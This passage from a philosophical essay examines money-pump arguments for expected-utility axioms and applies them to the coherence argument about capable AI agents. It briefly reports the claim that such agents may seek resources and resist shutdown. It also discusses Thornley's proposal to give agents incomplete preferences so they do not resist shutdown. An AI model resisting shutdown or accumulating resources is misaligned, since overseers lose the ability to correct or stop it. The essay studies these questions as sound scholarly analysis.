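By that standard Briggs's case is not a money pump, and on its own it would not show that Rhoda is irrational. But its payoffs are those of Gustafsson's fee pump with 0.005 added to each. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change Rhoda's choices, or those of any other agent in this debate. The two cases differ only in what she starts with. Someone who judges plans by their outcomes, as Hammond does, will find it hard to call her irrational in one case but not the other. Briggs could also deal with the endless offers more simply, by confining the argument to finite trees,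 in which an expected-utility maximizer never has to follow a dominated plan.

If Buchak's reply works in either case, it works in both, because Rhoda cannot decide at any single moment to decline both the fee and the gamble. Gustafsson uses "available" more loosely, for any plan that an agent could follow while intending to follow it, and he stipulates that every plan in his pumps is available in this sense. Buchak's reply does sound less convincing in the fee case, since it implies that Rhoda's own million was unavailable to her even though she could have kept it by declining twice.

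### Are only single acts rational or irrational?

Rabinowicz built the first money pump that works even against agents with foresight, but he denies that being open to exploitation proves an agent irrational. He argues that we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its effects, and that good grounds can lead to bad effects.

His example is an agent who expects to be brainwashed into doubting some hypothesis H. She thinks there is a one in five chance that her probability for H will drop to ½, and that if it does, the probability she ought to have is ¾. A bookmaker sells her two bets at prices she considers fair. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if the drop occurs. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a refund if the drop does not occur. If the drop does occur, he buys the second bet back for 10, which by then seems fair to her. She loses 1 either way, because she loses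 1 on the first bet if there is no drop, and gains 4 on the first but loses 5 on the second if there is. She can be made to lose even if she foresees this, provided that the bookmaker adds a small reward to each bet and she knows that he will make the later offer in any case. The bookmaker has exploited her, but she was justified in distrusting her future opinion.

Rabinowicz sees that this analogy is limited, because an agent with cyclic preferences does not expect her judgement to deteriorate. Neither does Rhoda. So he adds another analogy. A wife prefers y to x and x to z, and her husband prefers z to y. They own x together, and each can trade it without asking the other. An exploiter sells the wife y for x, then sells the husband z for y, then sells the wife x for z, charging a small fee each time. The couple have paid to get back what they had, though neither has cyclic preferences and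 each trade was rational for the one who made it. Rabinowicz thinks a single person over time is not essentially different from the couple. In his view, it is good to be well integrated over time, but rationality requires only that each decision suit the beliefs and values one has when making it.

Gustafsson, by contrast, holds that if a series of choices is irrational, then some choice in it, or some belief or preference behind it, must be irrational too, because people act only at particular moments. Rabinowicz can accept this and say that the series is costly but not irrational. So they agree that Rhoda's payment makes sense given her preferences, but disagree about whether a ban on knowingly paying for what one could keep for free applies to a whole course of action. I doubt that the example of the couple can settle this, since the exploiter there relies on two people who rank the same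 goods differently, and Rhoda has only one ranking.

### Resolute choice as the way out

A resolute Rhoda loses nothing in any of these cases. She listens, takes the bonus and keeps to L1, and in the fee pump she keeps her million without paying the fee. Gustafsson replies that resoluteness sounds attractive only until we spell out what it requires at the later node, where E has occurred and Rhoda must turn down a gamble worth 1.653 to her in favour of a million, which is worth 1.

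Perhaps she simply acts against her preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since her preferences already take in everything she cares about. McClennen argues that a way of choosing is rational if it serves the agent's ends, and that resolute agents do better by their own standards. He expects people to be resolute only where both the earlier and the later self gain by it. Rhoda meets that condition, since each self gets 1 if she is resolute and 0.995 if she is sophisticated. But Gustafsson points out that once E has occurred, the 0.995 is no longer one of her alternatives. She is then comparing 1 with 1.653, and she keeps the benefit of having been resolute whatever she does next. Etchart-Vincent takes up a reason for resoluteness that would still apply at that point, suggested by the psychologist George Ainslie. People treat each temptation as a test case, because giving in once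 makes it harder to resist the next time. That may well explain how dieters resist temptation, but it gives Rhoda no reason to be resolute in a choice she will face only once.

McClennen also held that adopting a plan changes how the agent later evaluates her options, so that when the time comes she no longer wants the gamble. Gustafsson replies that if Rhoda has to acquire different preferences to escape the pump, that counts against the ones she had. Machina's version avoids this objection, because on his view the agent's preferences do not change. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another toss. The mother refuses because he has had his chance, and she would have said the same beforehand.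 Few people would call her irrational. But her reason is fairness to Benjamin, and if the outcomes are described to include that fairness, she no longer violates Independence. It is harder to find a similar reason for Rhoda to care about an orange ball she did not draw.

A third possibility is that Rhoda cannot depart from the plan once she has adopted it. Gustafsson finds this hard to believe of ordinary planning. He adds that if she could bind herself in this way, the tree would have to include doing so as a further option at the start, perhaps at a price. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens and still sail on, but Etchart-Vincent declines to call that resolute, since he relied on the rope. Rabinowicz denies that resoluteness changes the tree, because a resolute agent is "not a robot" and has to decide at each node whether to go on with her plan. That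 seems right, but it means that she could still take the gamble, so she needs a reason not to.

The reason might be that she cares about keeping to her plans. Gustafsson objects that having once decided to do something gives her no reason to do it now, once the reasons for the decision have lapsed. He thinks that caring about not being money-pumped gives her no reason either, because a missed chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost. The best reply comes from Buchak's picture of the temporally extended agent. On that picture, Rhoda chose a whole plan and is carrying out the rest of it when she keeps the million, rather than deferring to an earlier self. Gustafsson would say that she can still reconsider, and that only what is still to come should matter when she does. This is the separability premise again, which resolute choosers reject, so neither side can use it to persuade the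 other.

Whether people can be resolute is a separate question. Etchart-Vincent reports that the few experiments available in 2002 found that people mostly based their decisions on what lay ahead and regularly departed from their plans.

### Wise choice

In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) proposed a middle position that he called wise choice. A wise agent asks of each plan in the tree whether she would carry it out if she adopted it, and she adopts the best of the plans that she would carry out. Like a sophisticated agent, she predicts her own conduct, but she allows that adopting a plan may affect what she later does. She therefore does not assume separability, nor does she assume that every plan in the tree is open to her.

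Whether a wise Rhoda pays the fee depends on her self-control. She declines it and keeps the million if she expects to stick to a resolution to keep the money, and pays if she expects to give in. Rabinowicz counts her as rational in both cases because he regards self-control as an ability that people have in varying degrees and can train, not as a requirement of rationality.

Wise choice thus avoids McClennen's apparent suggestion that everyone ought to be resolute, but it is still subject to the disputes over both resolute and sophisticated choice. If Rhoda keeps her million, a defender of wise choice must answer Gustafsson's question about why she turns down a gamble she would otherwise take. If she pays, the defence depends on Rabinowicz's claim that a person can be rational at every moment and still predictably lose money over time.

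## What follows for capable AI agents

Philosophers use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires. In AI safety, people have used them to predict how capable AI agents will behave. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early attempt in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, and the reasoning is now known as the coherence argument:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated plans.
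2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not follow dominated plans.
3. So sufficiently capable AI agents will behave as expected-utility maximizers.

People who accept the argument often add that such agents will probably seek resources and resist being shut down.

### Theorems and pumps

Writers on AI have often credited the first premise to "coherence theorems". The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no such theorems exist. These writers usually cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms. Their theorem is not about dominated plans. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but only for agents whose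 preferences are already complete and transitive.

The first premise therefore needs money pumps, and these rest on assumptions that one can reject. One axiom, Continuity, has no money pump. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that an agent that violates Continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk of it, and so on without end. This is odd, but the agent gets some safety for each penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering might behave this way. Bales suggests that one could keep Continuity as a simplifying assumption or work with a formal theory that omits it, although a theory with fewer axioms predicts less.

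Changing the question also makes some of the philosophers' disputes irrelevant. Buchak and Briggs disagreed about whether Rhoda's better plan was available to her, but a developer whose AI agent keeps losing money will want to fix it either way. It also doesn't matter whether resolute choice is rational if engineers can build resolute agents. But Gustafsson assumed that a money pump counts against an agent's preferences even if the agent will never face it. A prediction can't rest on that assumption, because a loss that never occurs gives nobody a reason to change anything.

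For an agent that looks ahead and violates Independence, the argument would have to include three claims. First, the agent will follow a dominated plan in some decision trees. Second, it will meet such trees often enough, and lose enough in them, that it or its developers will act. Third, they will act by giving it preferences that satisfy Independence, not by changing how it chooses.

### A dispute about foresight

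Gustafsson's fee pump shows that such trees exist, but this is easy to overlook. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 forum essay, urged readers to give up expected utility theory as an account of humans, AIs and superintelligences. Its author claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never form a plan that they will later abandon. Thornley replied in the comments that, on the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. Rhoda does this when she pays the fee, even though she follows her plan exactly. In a note added after publication, the author accepted the correction and described sophisticated choice as exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

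The mistake probably came from how the essay states Hammond's result, as the claim that dynamic consistency and separability together imply Independence. If dynamic consistency only means doing what one planned, sophisticated Rhoda satisfies both conditions and still violates Independence. Hammond's result also requires his premise about picking the same plan from a list.

After the concession, the essay's case rests on resolute choice. Its model is an investor who maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth, as in ergodicity economics. The author argued that this investor always cares about the whole course of their wealth, so keeping to the plan never goes against their preferences. A commenter answered that agents who satisfy Independence keep to their plans too. The essay contains no case in which the investor turns down something they would take if starting afresh, as Rhoda turns down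 the gamble, and it would need one to illustrate resolute choice. When gains and losses compound, the investor ranks bets by the expected logarithm of wealth, which is a form of expected utility theory. The author replied that the investor ranks bets by expected money when gains add up instead of compounding, so one part of a compound lottery can change how they rank the rest. That would violate Independence, but the investor would then need the same defence as a resolute Rhoda.

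### How much the losses matter

Bales doubts that capable agents will avoid every possible money pump. An exploiter needs to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the relevant goods. Ordinary events could also lead an agent through a series of choices that leaves it worse off, but that gives the agent reason to guard only against the series it is likely to meet. Satisfying the axioms would not stop someone from exploiting an AI by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive, yet companies survive in competitive markets.

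Rhoda's losses are also limited. She values a million at 1 and would pay at most 0.0099 to protect it, which is less than one percent of its value. A busy trading agent might face such choices thousands of times, and the losses would add up. But a developer could deal with the common cases without making the agent's preferences satisfy Independence everywhere.

Bales notes that effort spent making an agent satisfy the axioms could instead make it better at something else, and that maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in fine enough detail. He therefore prefers a weaker conclusion, that the threat of exploitation will push AI agents closer to expected-utility maximization, especially in situations they often encounter where exploitation is a real danger.

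Katja Grace (2021) had already defended a claim of this kind in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Rohin Shah had argued that the coherence argument cannot predict anything because any behaviour maximizes *some* utility function. For example, a creature twitching on the ground may value exactly that series of twitches. Grace replied that the preferences an agent actually has are what matter. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for evening access alone, which is less than it had for $5. One could invent a utility function that these choices maximize, but if the assistant really cares about money and gym access, it has a reason to change.

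Grace describes three ways pressure towards coherence could work. Agents may make themselves more coherent, designers and selection processes may favour coherent agents, and coherent agents may outcompete others. She thinks this pressure would also tend to make agents more goal-directed, because an agent that works against itself wastes effort. But she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and observes that humans still give Allais's answers after hundreds of thousands of years.

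### Changing preferences or keeping to a plan

Even strong pressure to avoid losses need not push an agent towards Independence. Suppose Rhoda could redesign herself before facing the fee pump. The table gives the value of each redesign, judged by her present preferences, in that pump and in a single choice between L3 and L4.

| What Rhoda becomes | In the fee pump | Choosing between L3 and L4 |
|---|---|---|
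| Sophisticated, as she is now | 0.995 (pays the fee) | 0.02 (L4) |
| An expected-utility maximizer with her present utilities | 0.9901 (takes the gamble if E occurs) | 0.02 (L4) |
| An expected-utility maximizer cautious enough to keep the million | 1 | 0.0121 (L3) |
| Resolute, with her present preferences | 1 | 0.02 (L4) |

If she became an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities, she would no longer pay the fee, but by her current preferences she would be worse off than if she had paid it. A more cautious utility function would let her keep her million but make her choose L3 over L4. No expected-utility maximizer has Allais's pattern, so any such redesign would make her give up something she now wants. If she is resolute, she gives up nothing in either case. If she can bind herself to a plan without giving up much, she should do that and keep her preferences.

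Bales makes a similar point about an AI with cyclic preferences that is designing its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it removes the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI considers worse.

Resolute choice requires more computation, however. The economist Jean-Yves Jaffray pointed out that a resolute agent that does not maximize expected utility can no longer use ordinary dynamic programming, which works backward through the tree and keeps only the best option at each node. If Rhoda used it, she would keep the gamble at the node after E, discard the million, and never find the plan she likes best. She has to compare whole plans. If a chance event has 20 possible results, each followed by a choice between two options, backward induction needs 20 comparisons, but an agent comparing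 whole plans has 2²⁰ of them to consider, or just over a million.

An expected-utility maximizer can find its best plan by backward induction and has no reason to depart from it later. A sophisticated Rhoda can also use backward induction but sometimes pays fees, while a resolute Rhoda avoids the fees but needs more computation. This planning advantage seems a better reason than the threat of exploiters to expect capable agents to come close to maximizing expected utility, since an agent plans all the time and may never meet an exploiter. But developers might give up the advantage in exchange for some other property they want.

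### Agents that leave some options unranked

Completeness raises a separate problem. An agent might not prefer a Fabergé egg to its long-lost wedding album, or the album to the egg. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete. Thornley has proposed building such gaps into AI agents so that they will not resist shutdown, so it matters for his proposal whether capable agents can keep them.

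Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between A and B, and also between B and A−, which is A minus a small fee. It starts with A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A−. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but if it makes both, it has paid a fee for what it had at the start. Gustafsson calls this pump non-forcing because the agent's preferences also allowed it to stop at A or B.

Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A will then not take A−. He argues that an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences can follow this policy without acting against its preferences. Suppose it turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If it prefers X to Y, the policy rules out Y, which conflicts with its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it also prefers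 X to Z. Both options are worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned X down.

Gustafsson's own argument for Completeness uses a pump that forces the loss. The agent again holds A and receives up to four offers, which end as soon as it accepts one. It may pay a fee and keep A (A−), pay a double fee and keep A (A−−), take B, or take B with a fee (B−). If it refuses everything, it keeps A for free. It prefers less of a fee to more, but every version of A is separated from every version of B by a gap. The reasoning starts from the last offer:

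1. At the fourth offer, the agent might take B− or keep A, since it prefers neither.
2. At the third, refusing B might therefore leave it with B−, which is worse, and cannot get it anything it prefers to B. So as a precaution it accepts B.
3. At the second, it is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and might take either.
4. At the first, refusing A− might leave it with A−−, and cannot get it anything it prefers to A−. So it pays the fee.

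The precautions make sense only if the agent can't rely on itself to avoid the worse options later. An agent with Thornley's policy will not accept A−− after refusing A−, or B− after refusing B, so it can safely refuse all four offers and keep A.

Gustafsson had considered this policy in his book as "the Conservative Approach", which he treats as a form of resolute choice. In a forum exchange, he objected that an agent already holding B has no reason to rule out A−, because it should no longer matter to the agent that it could once have had A. He added that wanting to avoid money pumps can't justify the policy on its own, since an agent can also avoid them by having complete preferences.

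These are reasonable objections to the policy as a requirement of rationality, but they do less to help the coherence argument. An agent with a gap between B and A− has to choose somehow, and it could follow a rule even without a reason for that rule. The policy is also much less demanding than resoluteness, which requires Rhoda to turn down something she prefers. And if either Completeness or the policy would prevent the loss, we can't infer which of the two capable agents will have from the prediction that they will avoid losses. Bales, however, suspects that the pump for Completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour.

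Sami Petersen formalizes the policy in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and rules out any that was previously worse than another of them. He proves that naive and sophisticated agents with incomplete preferences never end up with a dominated plan if they follow this rule in decision trees without chance events, and he extends the result to many trees with chance events. Backward induction gives no answer when the agent might choose either of two options, so for sophisticated agents Petersen uses a procedure due to Rabinowicz, which solves the tree separately for each way the agent might choose and then compares the solutions. He shows that a more standard choice rule can lead to a dominated plan even with this procedure.

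Critics worry that an agent following such a rule would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, since each option it turns down restricts what it may choose later. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone for the water. He also proves that when the agent meets options it had not foreseen, some gaps in its preferences always remain. One reply to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* was that the rule merely moves the whole restriction to the start, when the agent picks its plan. From then on it does behave like an agent with complete preferences, so if the gaps are meant to keep it willing to shut down, they can only do so by affecting which plan it picks.

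Thornley also argued that Completeness is doubly important because Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume it. The pumps for Transitivity and the full Independence axiom do assume it. But Completeness is not among the six assumptions behind the fee pump, which supports the weak version of Independence. Gustafsson also doesn't need it to rule out cycles in which the agent strictly prefers at least one option to the next and is indifferent at the other steps. An agent with incomplete preferences could still have Allais's preferences among the lotteries it does rank, and it would then pay the fee.

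Thornley's policy would not protect an agent with Rhoda's preferences. Suppose Rhoda declines to pay, turning down a sure 0.995, and E then occurs. The gamble is now worth 1.653 to her, so the policy lets her take it. A stricter policy of never completing a *plan* that was worse than one she turned down would rule out the gamble, because the plan that includes it was worth only 0.9901. But she would then be acting against her present preference, which Thornley's policy was supposed to avoid. His proof does not apply to her because it relies on one fixed ranking of the options at both nodes, and Rhoda's ranking of the gamble and the million depends on what else might have happened. Petersen's results for trees with chance events do not cover her either, because they concern agents who resemble a committee of expected-utility maximizers, and no member of such a committee has her preferences.

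### What kind of choosers there are

Few people seem to be sophisticated in the required sense. In a 2009 experiment, John Hey and Gianna Lotito observed how people chose in decision trees and how much they valued the trees. Very few subjects were sophisticated. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute. If AI agents are like this, the fee pump will rarely work on them, because naive and resolute agents both decline to pay. The naive ones would still be vulnerable to simpler pumps.

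People are a poor guide to AI agents, though. Asking a language model to rank pairs of lotteries could reveal Allais's preferences, but not whether the model is naive, sophisticated or resolute, because all three kinds of agent would give the same answers if they had those preferences. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to describe the whole tree in advance and then let the model choose at each node. A model that prefers L1 to L2, and the gamble to the million, would be sophisticated if it paid the fee. If it declined to pay and later took the gamble, it would be naive or myopic. If it declined both the fee and the gamble, it would be resolute.
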